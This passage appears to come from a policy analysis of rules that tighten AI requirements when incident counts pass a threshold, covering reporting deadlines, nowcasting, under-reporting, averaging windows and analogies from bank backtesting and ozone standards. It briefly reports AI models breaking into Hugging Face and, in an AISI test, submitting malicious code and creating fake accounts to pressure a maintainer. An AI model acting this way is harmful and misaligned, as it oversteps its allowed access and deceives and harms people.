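
A tightening rule should not count incidents by the date their reports arrive, because that date partly depends on when companies decided to search for them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A search like that can put several months of incidents into a single month's reports.

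Anyone who builds a count from public sources also has to wait for publication. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October, about three months later. Some news of the incident probably came out sooner, since GovAI's September 18 brief mentions an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

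### What the deadlines cover

Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York adopted its version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

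| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of the incident |
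| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, or 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

None of these deadlines is counted from the incident itself. A company that takes a year to notice an incident and reports it the next day meets every deadline in the table. The wording also affects how long a company can investigate before the countdown starts. A developer may suspect for weeks that its model caused some damage before the developer "determines" that a reportable incident has occurred, and a victim may know about a break-in long before anyone traces it to a model.

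Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would give developers at most 24 hours from discovery to report an incident, so that a government agency could help contain the damage. Speed matters a great deal for containment but less for a monthly count, since cutting a deadline from 15 days to 1 saves two weeks at most. Better monitoring that found the false police tip within a week would have saved nearly two months. A regulator mainly worried about lag should therefore press companies to improve monitoring before it shortens their deadlines.

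In the running example, reports take an average of a month to enter the official count, longer than any deadline in the table. This is because some companies file late, and the regulator has to check each report, decide whether it meets the definition and merge duplicates. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, which helps because a count needs little more than the date and type of incident. Officials can remove a case later if it turns out not to qualify.

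The US federal government's position is less clear. In October 2026 a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies that they had to disclose incidents involving their models. Aydogan, citing Axios, reported that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

The official guidance that followed does not confirm a legal duty. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. NSA's announcement (2026) said only that the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. The guidance covers training and evaluation, so a wider mandate could exist alongside it. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed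 no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and that one of its leaders still had to build the reporting system. For now the mandate seems to rest on political pressure, which is a poor basis for a steady count.

Even when Congress creates a reporting duty, it can take years to produce any data. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24. The responsible agency had missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule by the time SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported the new target. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

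### Estimating the current count

A regulator does not have to wait for every report before estimating the true count. A *nowcast* is an estimate of the current true count, made from the reports received so far. Epidemiologists use the same method for diseases when laboratories report cases late. It requires a record of how quickly past reports arrived:

estimated count = reports received so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive by that age

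Suppose that, in the running example, 40% of reports arrive in the month when a company discovers the incident (month 0), 30% in month 1, 20% in month 2 and 10% in month 3. The average delay is one month, as before. The regulator has 40% of the reports it will eventually receive by the end of month 0, 70% by the end of month 1 and 90% by the end of month 2.

Now suppose that incidents have started to rise, and that the regulator has received 9, 10 and 8 reports for the last three months.

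| Month of discovery | Reports so far | Share normally in | Corrected count | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months ago | 9 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Last month | 10 | 70% | 14 | 2.5 |
| This month | 8 | 40% | 20 | 5.5 |

The raw counts look flat and average 9, so a rule with a threshold of 10 would not trigger. The corrected counts double in two months and average almost 15. If the true count had stayed at 10 throughout, the raw counts would have been about 9, 7 and 4, and the regulator would have seen a false improvement.

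The newest estimate is the least certain because it depends on the fewest reports. Each report for the current month adds 2.5 to the corrected count, while each report for two months ago adds only 1.1. If every incident has the same chance *p* of reaching the regulator by now, independently of the others, the typical error is about √(N(1 − p)/p), where N is the true number of incidents. The errors in the table come from this formula, using the corrected counts for N. They include only chance variation in which reports have arrived, not any error in the shares.

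This uncertainty could trigger the rule by accident. At the running example's current rate of 4 incidents a month, an average of 1.6 reports, or 40%, arrive in the month of discovery. In about 8% of months, chance alone will bring in 4 or more, which makes the corrected count at least 10 (4 divided by 40%). A regulator that acted on the newest month alone would tighten requirements about once a year even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

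It could ignore the newest month, which would add another month's delay. Or it could divide all the reports in the table by the sum of the shares, which gives 27 ÷ 2.0, or 13.5 a month. This is a little lower than the plain average of the corrected counts because it gives less weight to the newest month, when a rising count is highest. But its typical error is about 1.5, compared with 2 for the plain average. Both estimates are well above the threshold.

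The correction makes up for most of the month's delay in reporting but not for the month's delay in discovery, because the table groups incidents by when companies discovered them. If discovery takes a month, the 20 incidents assigned to this month happened last month, and the regulator has no reports of incidents that happened this month. With no reports to correct, officials would have to forecast the number of incidents this month, perhaps by assuming that the recent trend has continued.

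### When companies change how they report

A nowcast relies on past reporting delays, so it can be wrong when those delays change. Suppose a new law cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and the share of reports arriving in the month of discovery rises from 40% to 60%. With a true count of 10, the regulator would receive 6 reports that month, divide by the old 40%, and get 15. Requirements would tighten because companies were reporting faster. If companies slowed down until only 20% of reports arrived in the first month, 20 incidents would produce 4 reports and a corrected count of 10, half the true number.

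The regulator can look for such changes by comparing how many reports arrive in month 0 and month 1. In the example, the ratio should be about four to three. But with only a few incidents a month, the ratio varies so much by chance that a real change may take many months to show. New shares also take time to measure, since nobody knows what fraction of reports arrived early until the late ones are in. Officials who used only the reports already received would overestimate how fast companies report, because the slowest reports would be missing.

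When a law changes the reporting deadline, officials know the date of the change. The rule could specify that, for the first few months afterward, they use only data from months for which nearly all reports should have arrived under either the old or the new deadline. This makes the rule slower for a while, but it prevents the deadline change itself from tightening requirements.

A few reports will always arrive later than the record allows for. A regulator that treated its count as complete after three months would have closed its figures for May before Anthropic reported the first visa application. Regulators should keep old months open and check from time to time how much the counts have grown.

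### Incidents that nobody reports

The nowcast estimates how many reports will eventually arrive, so it cannot account for incidents that are never reported. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects were reported. In the median study, 94% went unreported. At that rate, persuading people to report another 6% of side effects would double the count.

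AI developers should do better than that, since they keep logs and some are legally required to report. But they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Some agents have no developer watching them. Matias and Zhang describe hundreds of thousands of agent tools that people had deployed and downloaded by early 2026. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. If someone released such a worm, the company that trained the model might never know. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that reaches beyond the leading developers.

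Aviation deals with the fear of punishment by rewarding people who report. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and someone who files within 10 days of an accidental violation can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The Super Intelligence Force took a similar approach in November 2026, when it advised federal agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* on the software company Emergent's news page. If this works, reports will rise without any rise in harm, and they may fall again when the protection ends.

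A new legal duty to report can have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the agents in the running example cause 12 serious incidents a month but companies report only a third of them, so the official count is 4. If a new law then gets companies to report every incident, the count rises to 12 and requirements tighten, although the agents are no more dangerous than before.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers chose 10 because they thought the public should not have to tolerate more than 10 serious incidents a month, requirements should have been tighter all along, and the new law only exposed this. If they chose 10 because it was two and a half times the count at the time, so that reaching it would indicate things were getting worse, the tightening is a false alarm. Lawmakers should state the purpose when they set the threshold, because afterwards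 each side will prefer the interpretation that suits it.

If the threshold is meant to detect change, a calibration period can prevent the false alarm. For the first year, the regulator would publish the new count but run the rule on the old one, using only the kinds of report it received before. If the old count averaged 4 a month over that year and the new count averaged 12, the regulator could then raise the threshold from 10 to 30. Without the old count, the rule would be switched off for the year, and any real rise in that time would become part of the new baseline. Even the old count could be inflated, however, because companies that used to report voluntarily may report more once the law requires it.

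Audits directly measure the share of incidents that companies fail to report. Suppose auditors search a random sample of company logs, find 30 serious incidents, and learn that the companies reported 18 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 60%, so an official count of 6 a month implies about 10 actual incidents. With a sample this small, the rate could easily be 50% or 70%, which would put the true count between about 9 and 12. One audit may therefore not be enough to tell whether the count is over the threshold, but repeated audits would show whether reports rose because there were more incidents or because reporting improved.

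An independent count can help estimate how many incidents never appear in developers' logs. Suppose companies report 48 incidents in a year, and researchers working from news stories, insurance claims and victims' complaints separately find 20. If 15 of those 20 are also among the 48, companies reported 75% of the incidents the researchers found. Applying the same rate to all incidents gives an estimated total of 48 ÷ 0.75, or 64. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. The method requires the two lists to be independent, which they seldom are. A dramatic incident is likely to reach both the regulator and the newspapers, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

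A wider duty to report can make the count less reliable. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage people from taking part or swamp the system with poor data. Drawing on systems in other high-risk fields, they recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harms. A tightening rule would work best if it counted only the mandatory reports, because voluntary ones depend heavily on goodwill. Near misses would then need their own mandatory category to count towards tightening.

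### Interest rates and revised data

Central banks have long had to act on figures that statisticians later revise. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, measured the consequences for the Taylor rule, a formula that recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. For each quarter from 1987 to 1992, Orphanides calculated the recommended rate twice, once from the estimates Federal Reserve staff had at the time and once from later, revised data.

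The rule's recommendations differed considerably depending on whether they were based on the revised data or the data available at the time. The revised data also gave a misleading picture of how the Federal Reserve had behaved, because its officials had been responding to different numbers. An economist who judged the rule by the revised figures would have been testing a policy that nobody could have followed, since those figures did not exist when officials made their decisions.

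The output gap was a major source of trouble. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to the US gap were about as large as the gap itself. In the standard Taylor rule, each percentage point of error in the gap moves the recommended rate by half a point, so a 3-point error would move it by 1.5 points.

An incident count should be easier to correct than an estimate of the output gap, because late reports nearly always raise the count, and by a fairly predictable amount, whereas revisions to the gap can go either way. Nobody observes the gap directly, but most incidents that companies report late eventually enter the count. To benefit from this, the regulator has to save a dated copy of every version of its figures. Without those copies, it cannot measure how quickly reports arrive, and anyone who later checks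 the rule against history will be using numbers that officials did not have at the time.

But Orphanides and van Norden found that most of the revisions arose because economists could not yet tell whether the latest movement in output was a lasting change in trend or a temporary swing. More complete data at the time would not have solved this. Similarly, a regulator with a perfect nowcast of 14 incidents, after months of about 10, would not know whether the increase would last.

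## Choosing the averaging window and the threshold

Even a complete count of incidents varies by chance, so the rule can tighten requirements when the underlying rate has not risen. A regulator can make these false alarms rarer by averaging over more months or setting a higher threshold, but both delay the response to a real rise. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on whether incidents happen independently or in clusters.

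### How far an average runs behind

A simple average gives every month in the window the same weight:

average = (sum of the last *w* monthly counts) ÷ *w*

When incidents rise linearly, the average equals the level at the middle of the window, so it lags the present by half the window's length, which is a month and a half for a three-month window and six months for a twelve-month one. The latest monthly count itself lags the present by half a month, so a *w*-month average lags that count by (*w* − 1)/2 months.

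If the monthly incident count rises by one each month, the latest count is 11 when the three-month average reaches 10, and 15 or 16 when the twelve-month average does. If the count rose by two each month, each average would lag by the same number of months but fall twice as far below the latest count.

### False alarms when incidents are independent or clustered

In the running example, the regulator expects 4 incidents a month and tightens requirements when the average reaches 10. If incidents happen independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* incidents is

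P(*n*) = e^(−μ) μ^*n* ÷ *n*!

where μ is the expected number. With μ = 4, a count of 10 or more comes up in about 0.8% of months, or once in ten years. A regulator who believed that incidents were independent would have little reason to average at all.

AI incidents probably aren't independent. Many companies build agents on the same few models, so one flaw can cause trouble at several of them in the same month. The 19 mistaken visa applications in August 2026, for example, all came from one model. The negative binomial distribution allows for this kind of clustering. It has the same mean as the Poisson but a larger variance:

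variance = μ + μ² ÷ *k*

A smaller *k* means more clustering. With μ = 4 and *k* = 4/3, the monthly count has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, compared with 4 and 2 if incidents were independent. This could happen if an average month had slightly fewer than two separate causes, and each cause produced slightly more than two incidents on average. Just over half of the causes would produce only one incident, and a few would produce many.

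| Window | False alarms, independent incidents | False alarms, clustered incidents | Delay on a steady line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% of months | 9% | 0.5 months |
| 3 months | 0.001% | 2% | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | Practically none | Under 0.01% | 6 months |

With clustering, a regulator who looked at one month at a time would tighten requirements by mistake about once a year. The three-month average cuts false alarms to 2% of months. These tend to come in runs, because a bad month stays in three successive averages, so a new false alarm would begin only once every six or seven years. That improvement is worth one extra month of delay. The twelve-month window almost eliminates false alarms but adds another four and a half months of delay, which is much harder to justify. Clustering is therefore the reason to average, and the amount of clustering should determine the length of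 the window.

The table assumes that each cluster ends within the month. If a flaw caused incidents for half a year, high months would follow one another, and a three-month average would give much less protection. A new regulator will not know how long clusters last, or even have a good estimate of the variance. With two years of monthly counts and a true variance of 16, the estimate could easily be 8 or 24. The regulator could sensibly start with a window of about three months and publish a date for recalculating it.

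### Setting the threshold to suit the window

A longer window allows a lower threshold. With the clustered counts above, a twelve-month average reaches 7 by chance in about 1.3% of months, which is less often than a three-month average reaches 10. The twelve-month rule is better at detecting a moderate lasting rise but slower to detect a large one. If the rate rose to 9 a month and stayed there, the twelve-month average would reach its threshold of 7 in the eighth month, while the three-month average would reach 10 only by chance. If the rate rose to 12, the three-month average would reach its threshold in the third month and the twelve-month average in the fifth.

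A lower threshold suits only a rule meant to detect change. In a rule meant to cap harm at 10 a month, a threshold of 7 would tighten requirements at a level of harm that lawmakers had decided to accept.

The opposite error, failing to tighten when the rate has risen, is also common. If the true rate is exactly 10 a month, the average will be at or above 10 only about half the time, however long the window is. A regulator that wants to respond reliably to a rate of 10 must set the threshold somewhat lower and accept more false alarms.

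### Weighted averages and the cumulative sum

Another option is to give recent months more weight. The usual formula updates the previous average each month:

new average = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × previous average

With λ = 0.5, the latest month has a weight of one half, the month before it a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. When the monthly count changes at a constant rate, this average lags the latest count by (1 − λ)/λ months.

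When the incident rate rises or falls steadily, a weighted average lags as much as a simple average with the same amount of noise, despite the extra weight on recent months. If the regulator sets λ to 2/(*w* + 1), the weighted average and a simple *w*-month average both lag by (*w* − 1)/2 months, and they vary equally by chance provided that months are independent. The weighted average responds more strongly when the rate jumps. After a long run of months with 4 incidents, one month with 16 lifts a weighted average with λ = 0.5 to 10, but a simple three-month average only to 8. The stronger response is an advantage if the jump is real and a drawback if it is one bad month.

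The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does not use a window. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for checking the quality of manufactured goods. The regulator picks a reference level between the expected rate and the rate it wants to detect, and keeps a running total of how far each count exceeds that level:

new total = previous total + latest count − reference level, or 0 if that is negative

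Requirements tighten when the total reaches a limit. In the running example, the reference level could be 7, halfway between 4 and 10, with a limit of 12. Months with 4 incidents keep the total at or near zero. Each month with 9 incidents adds 2 to the total, so six in a row reach the limit.

The next table compares this test with the averages when the count stays at 4 for a long time, then rises to a new level and remains exactly there. With the clustered counts, each of the four rules would give a false alarm in roughly 1% to 2% of months.

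| Rule | Rise to 9 | Rise to 12 | Rise to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average, threshold 10 | Never tightens | Month 3 | Month 2 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.5, threshold 10 | Never tightens | Month 2 | Month 1 |
| Twelve-month average, threshold 7 | Month 8 | Month 5 | Month 3 |
| CUSUM, reference level 7, limit 12 | Month 6 | Month 3 | Month 2 |

CUSUM detects large jumps as quickly as the three-month average does, and it also catches the smaller lasting rise. But any lasting rate above 7 will eventually tighten requirements, so the real threshold becomes 7 instead of 10. CUSUM is also harder for companies to follow, because a month with 9 incidents could trigger new requirements one year and not the next, depending on the running total beforehand. For a binding rule, the simple average is easier to explain and to defend in court. The regulator could still run CUSUM alongside it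 to decide when to investigate.

### How bank supervisors count bad days

The closest existing rule to the running example applies to banks that trade securities. These banks must hold capital against trading losses, and many use their own models to calculate how much. Each day the model forecasts the bank's value at risk, a loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors backtest the model by counting how many days out of the last 250, about a year of trading, had a loss larger than the forecast. They call these days exceptions, and a correct model should have 2.5 of them on average.

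The rule comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators put into law. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set up a formal quarterly count of exceptions and linked it to a multiplier. A bank's capital requirement for market risk is roughly its value at risk times this multiplier, so a bank with more exceptions has to hold more capital. The multipliers in the current standard, *Internal models approach*, are lower because they apply to a different measure of risk, but the highest is still one third more than the lowest.

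| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard | Chance that a correct model has at least this many | Chance that a poor model has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | – | – |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
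| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 77.9% |

The poor model in the last column has losses above its forecast on 3% of days. The error rates come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A single threshold would not work, because supervisors would penalise about one correct model in nine if they acted at five exceptions and miss more than three-quarters of these poor models if they waited for ten. Poor models closer to the standard are even harder to catch. One with losses above its forecast on 2% of days has fewer than five exceptions 43.9% of the time.

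The Basel Committee therefore made the response depend on the strength of the evidence. Nothing happens in the green zone. In the yellow zone, supervisors presume that the multiplier should rise unless the bank proves that its model is sound. For the red zone, the committee committed to an "automatic and non-discretionary increase".

The increases in the yellow zone are meant to bring a poor model up to standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days when it should cover 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, a forecast that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times as large as one that covers 98%, so a multiplier of 3 should rise by about 0.4. The committee chose the increases partly to allow for markets in which extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies.

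The standard's yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the smallest number for which a correct model has that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. A correct model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 10.8%, not the 5% that the definition seems to imply. Supervisors repeat the test every quarter, so the chance that a correct model lands in the yellow zone at least once over several years is higher still.

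The regulator in the running example could use zones too. A three-month average of 7 or more would occur by chance in about 12% of months, close to the false alarm rate for Basel's yellow zone. At that level, companies might have to explain the incidents and show that their safeguards still work. Requirements would tighten automatically at 10, which the average reaches by chance in 2% of months. Basel's red zone has a far lower false alarm rate. To match it, the regulator would have to raise the upper threshold or lengthen the window.

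### March 2020

All of Basel's error rates assume that exceptions occur independently, but the Basel Committee knew in 1996 that they might not. It wrote that if market behavior suddenly changed, a sound model could produce many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. Supervisors might then need to respond differently, but the Committee wanted them to do so only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

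The COVID-19 crash created those circumstances. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the most important US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. The average was 6.3 per bank, enough to put the average bank in the yellow zone in a single quarter, whereas a correct model would have about 0.6 exceptions per quarter. Without intervention, the higher multipliers would have added about $3.3 billion to capital requirements while the banks were already under strain, and regulators feared that banks would cut back on lending and trading.

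US regulators first let banks keep their end-of-2019 multiplier until September 30, 2020. They then looked into what had caused the exceptions and excluded all those from March 6 to March 27. Exceptions outside those dates still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end accounting adjustments or to risks particular to one bank.

Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, tested whether bad models were to blame by running several standard forecasting models on a simple mix of shares and bonds. The best had 6 exceptions that quarter and the worst had 11, so the banks' own models had done about as well as could be expected. This supports the decision to exclude the exceptions. However, the paper acknowledges that banks have reasons to forecast losses cautiously, and a cautious forecast produces fewer exceptions even if it comes from a mediocre model. Models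 that were updated less often did worse. One type had 11 exceptions when it used week-old data and settings from 2019, compared with 6 when the analysts updated it daily.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let the multiplier rise but offset its effect. The PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) gives the example of a bank whose exceptions rise from 4 to 10, which raises its multiplier from 3 to 4 and its requirement based on value at risk from 1,000 to 1,333. The bank can subtract the extra 333 from a separate requirement for risks that its model leaves out, so its total does not change. The arrangement ended on September 30, according to the PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020). In the euro area, the ECB (2020) temporarily reduced a different multiplier, which supervisors set by judgement.

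A flaw in a widely used AI model could likewise produce ten incidents with a single cause. One safeguard is to count root causes as well as incidents, much as Gomez and colleagues group related events before judging their severity. But the argument for discounting a cluster is weaker for AI than it was for banks. Exceptions are supposed to measure the quality of a bank's model, and the banks had not caused the crash. If a faulty AI model harms ten hospitals, the fault is in the model the regulator oversees, and ten hospitals have suffered. A threshold meant to limit harm should therefore count all ten incidents, while one meant to detect a worsening trend could count the flaw once if the rule says so in advance.

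### Three years of ozone readings

The US ozone standard relies on much more averaging. Ground-level ozone, a component of smog, depends heavily on the weather, so a hot summer can make an area's air look worse even if its emissions have not changed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the current limit at 0.070 parts per million in 2015. EPA's *Finding of Failure To Attain and Reclassification of the Missouri Portion* (2024), a decision about St. Louis, explains the calculation:

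1. For each day, take the highest eight-hour average at each monitoring station.
2. For each year, take the fourth-highest of these daily figures.
3. Average the yearly figures over three years and drop any digits after the third decimal place.
4. Use the station with the highest result to represent the whole area.

Using the fourth-highest day excludes the three worst days of each year before averaging. A rule for AI incidents could likewise exclude the worst month, but that month might contain the harms the rule is meant to address.

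The St. Louis readings show that a three-year average can hide a bad year. In 2023 all ten stations with complete data were above 0.070, but the three-year average at three of them still met the standard. One of these, in St. Louis County, had readings of 0.065, 0.061 and 0.077, which average 0.067, so it met the standard even though 2023 was by far its worst year. The area as a whole still failed because its highest station averaged 0.074.

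Areas that violate the standard fall into five classes: Marginal, Moderate, Serious, Severe and Extreme. Each class has stricter requirements than the last and a later deadline for meeting the standard. If an area misses its deadline, the law automatically moves it up at least one class, unless it qualifies for a one-year extension. EPA has six months after the deadline to publish the result, and in its decision it describes the underlying calculation as involving "no judgment or discretion".

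St. Louis had to meet the standard by August 3, 2024. EPA reclassified it from Moderate to Serious on December 31, within the six months allowed. But the readings came from 2021 to 2023, so they were two and a half years old on average when the new class took effect. The area's previous reclassification, from Marginal to Moderate, took longer. The deadline for meeting the standard was in August 2021, and EPA did not publish its finding until October 2022, eight months after its six-month limit had passed.

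An earlier case under an older ozone standard went much worse. St. Louis was then a Moderate area with a deadline of November 15, 1996, and its readings for 1994 to 1996 were too high. EPA acknowledged that it should have ruled on the area by May 15, 1997 and had not. EPA's *Determination of Nonattainment as of November 15, 1996* (2003) sets out what followed:

- In March 1999, after two environmental groups had sued, the agency proposed to reclassify the area but gave it a chance to qualify for an extension because of pollution blowing in from elsewhere.
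- In January 2001 a federal court ordered the agency to decide.
- In March 2001 the agency reclassified the area as Serious. It then postponed the effective date and, in June, withdrew the decision and extended the deadline.
- In November 2002 an appeals court struck down the extension and ordered the agency to reclassify the area immediately.
- On January 30, 2003 the area became Serious, more than six years after it had missed its deadline.

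By then the air had improved. On May 12, 2003, EPA (2003) found that St. Louis had met the standard in 2000 to 2002, and released Missouri from drawing up the stricter plan, which was not due until the following January. The agency credited emission controls already in place, so the tightening had contributed nothing. When pollution changes at a steady rate, a three-year average lags by only a year and a half. The rest of the delay came from officials and courts deciding whether to apply a result that anyone could have calculated in early 1997.

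Reclassification also takes time to clean the air. Under a rule from EPA (2025), a state has up to 18 months to submit its new plan and up to 18 more to bring in some of the required controls on industry, unless the next clean-air deadline requires faster action. In June 2026, EPA (2026) proposed that a reclassified area have to meet only the requirements specific to its new class. That could let an area drop unfinished duties from its old class by missing a deadline.

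Officials can also decide that part of the measured pollution should not count. Phoenix had the same August 2024 deadline as St. Louis, but in March 2026 EPA (2026) declined to move Phoenix from Moderate to Serious, finding that the area would have met the standard without emissions from abroad. The Clean Air Act allows this, though Sierra Club (2026) and three other groups have petitioned a court to review the decision. AI developers could make a similar argument about incidents in which foreign hackers misused their models. Lawmakers should decide before the first dispute whether such incidents count, because excluding them afterwards could bring the average back below the threshold.

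## Adding up the delays when AI advances fast

If incidents rise by one a month, five months of delay mean five more incidents a month. When incidents keep doubling, the same delay costs much more. If they double every *d* months and the total lag is *L* months, then by the time stricter requirements take effect

incidents a month = threshold × 2^(*L*/*d*)

The exponent *L*/*d* is the lag measured in doubling times, so harm reaches twice the threshold after a lag of one doubling time and four times the threshold after two. In the running example, discovery, reporting and application take five months, not counting the delay from averaging. In that time, incidents that double every four months rise from 10 to 24 a month, while incidents that double every twelve months rise only to 13.

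Because the delays add up, cutting a month from any of them has the same effect. With a four-month doubling time, each month cut lowers the final level by about 16%. A regulator can therefore start with the delay that is easiest to shorten. A nowcast requires little from companies beyond the reports they already file, whereas giving them a month less to apply new requirements would probably meet resistance.

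### What averaging adds

When a count doubles at regular intervals, its average lags by slightly less than half the window, because the latest months contain most of the incidents. To find the delay, suppose that agents now cause *h* incidents a month. They caused *h* × 2^(−*s*/*d*) a month *s* months ago, and averaging that over the last *w* months gives

average = *h* × (1 − 2^(−*w*/*d*)) ÷ (0.693 × *w*/*d*)

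where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This average equals the true rate at some earlier moment, *a* months ago, when the rate was *h* × 2^(−*a*/*d*). Setting the two equal and solving for *a* gives the delay:

*a* = *d* × log₂[0.693 × (*w*/*d*) ÷ (1 − 2^(−*w*/*d*))]

For a twelve-month window and a four-month doubling time, *w*/*d* is 3. The expression in brackets is then 2.08 ÷ 0.875, or 2.38. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.25, so averaging adds 1.25 doubling times, or five months. The other delays add five more months, so the total lag is ten months, or 2.5 doubling times, and 10 × 2^2.5 is about 57.

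| Doubling time | Window | Delay from averaging | Total lag | Incidents a month when requirements take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 0.5 months | 5.5 months | 26 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.4 months | 6.4 months | 30 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5.0 months | 10.0 months | 57 |
| 12 months | 1 month | 0.5 months | 5.5 months | 14 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | 15 |
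| 12 months | 12 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months | 19 |

The choice of window makes little difference when growth is slow, but when growth is fast, a twelve-month window nearly doubles the final level compared with a three-month one. With the twelve-month window, agents would also cause about 270 serious incidents between the moment the true rate passes 10 and the day the requirements take effect, compared with about 120 with the three-month window. Shortening the window from three months to one helps much less and causes more false alarms.

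These figures assume that growth stays at the same pace throughout the lag. They are too low if growth speeds up, and too high if companies improve their safeguards before the rule tightens, as some would after several bad months.

### When no threshold is low enough

Lawmakers who want to keep harm below a cap have to set the threshold lower than the cap, to leave room for growth during the lag:

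threshold = cap ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose the cap is 10 incidents a month, incidents double every twelve months, and the regulator uses a three-month average. The rule should trigger when that average reaches 6.9 incidents a month. If incidents cluster, the average would reach that level by chance in about 12% of months, so the rule would sometimes trigger unnecessarily, but it could still keep incidents under the cap.

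If incidents double every four months, the same calculation gives a threshold of 3.3 incidents a month. Agents in the example already cause 4 a month, so requirements would tighten on the day the rule began, and counting incidents would no longer affect the timing.

A threshold can work only if it is above the current level of harm, which requires

*L*/*d* < log₂(cap ÷ current level)

For a cap of 10 and a current level of 4, the total delay must stay below 1.32 doubling times. If incidents double every four months, that is 5.3 months, and discovery, reporting and application already take 5. Counting incidents over even a one-month window adds half a month, bringing the total to 5.5, so the rule fails with any window of a month or more. With a three-month window, the rule stops working once incidents double faster than every 4.9 months, and with a twelve-month window, once they double faster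 than every 7.9 months.

Staying just inside the limit isn't enough either. If companies applied new requirements in one month instead of three, the threshold for a four-month doubling time would rise to 4.6, which is above 4. But a three-month average of clustered counts would still reach the threshold by chance in about 35% of months.

Starting earlier helps more. If lawmakers had adopted the rule when agents caused 1 incident a month, the limit would have been 3.3 doubling times, or about 13 months. Halving the starting level adds one doubling time to the limit. Lawmakers could also accept a higher cap. With a three-month window and a four-month doubling time, a threshold of 7 would let harm reach about 21 incidents a month, which they may or may not be able to defend.

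If none of this is possible and they still mean to keep harm at 10, the stricter requirements should apply immediately. The arithmetic already shows that the requirements are needed, so a rule that waits for more incidents would only delay them.

### Sudden jumps

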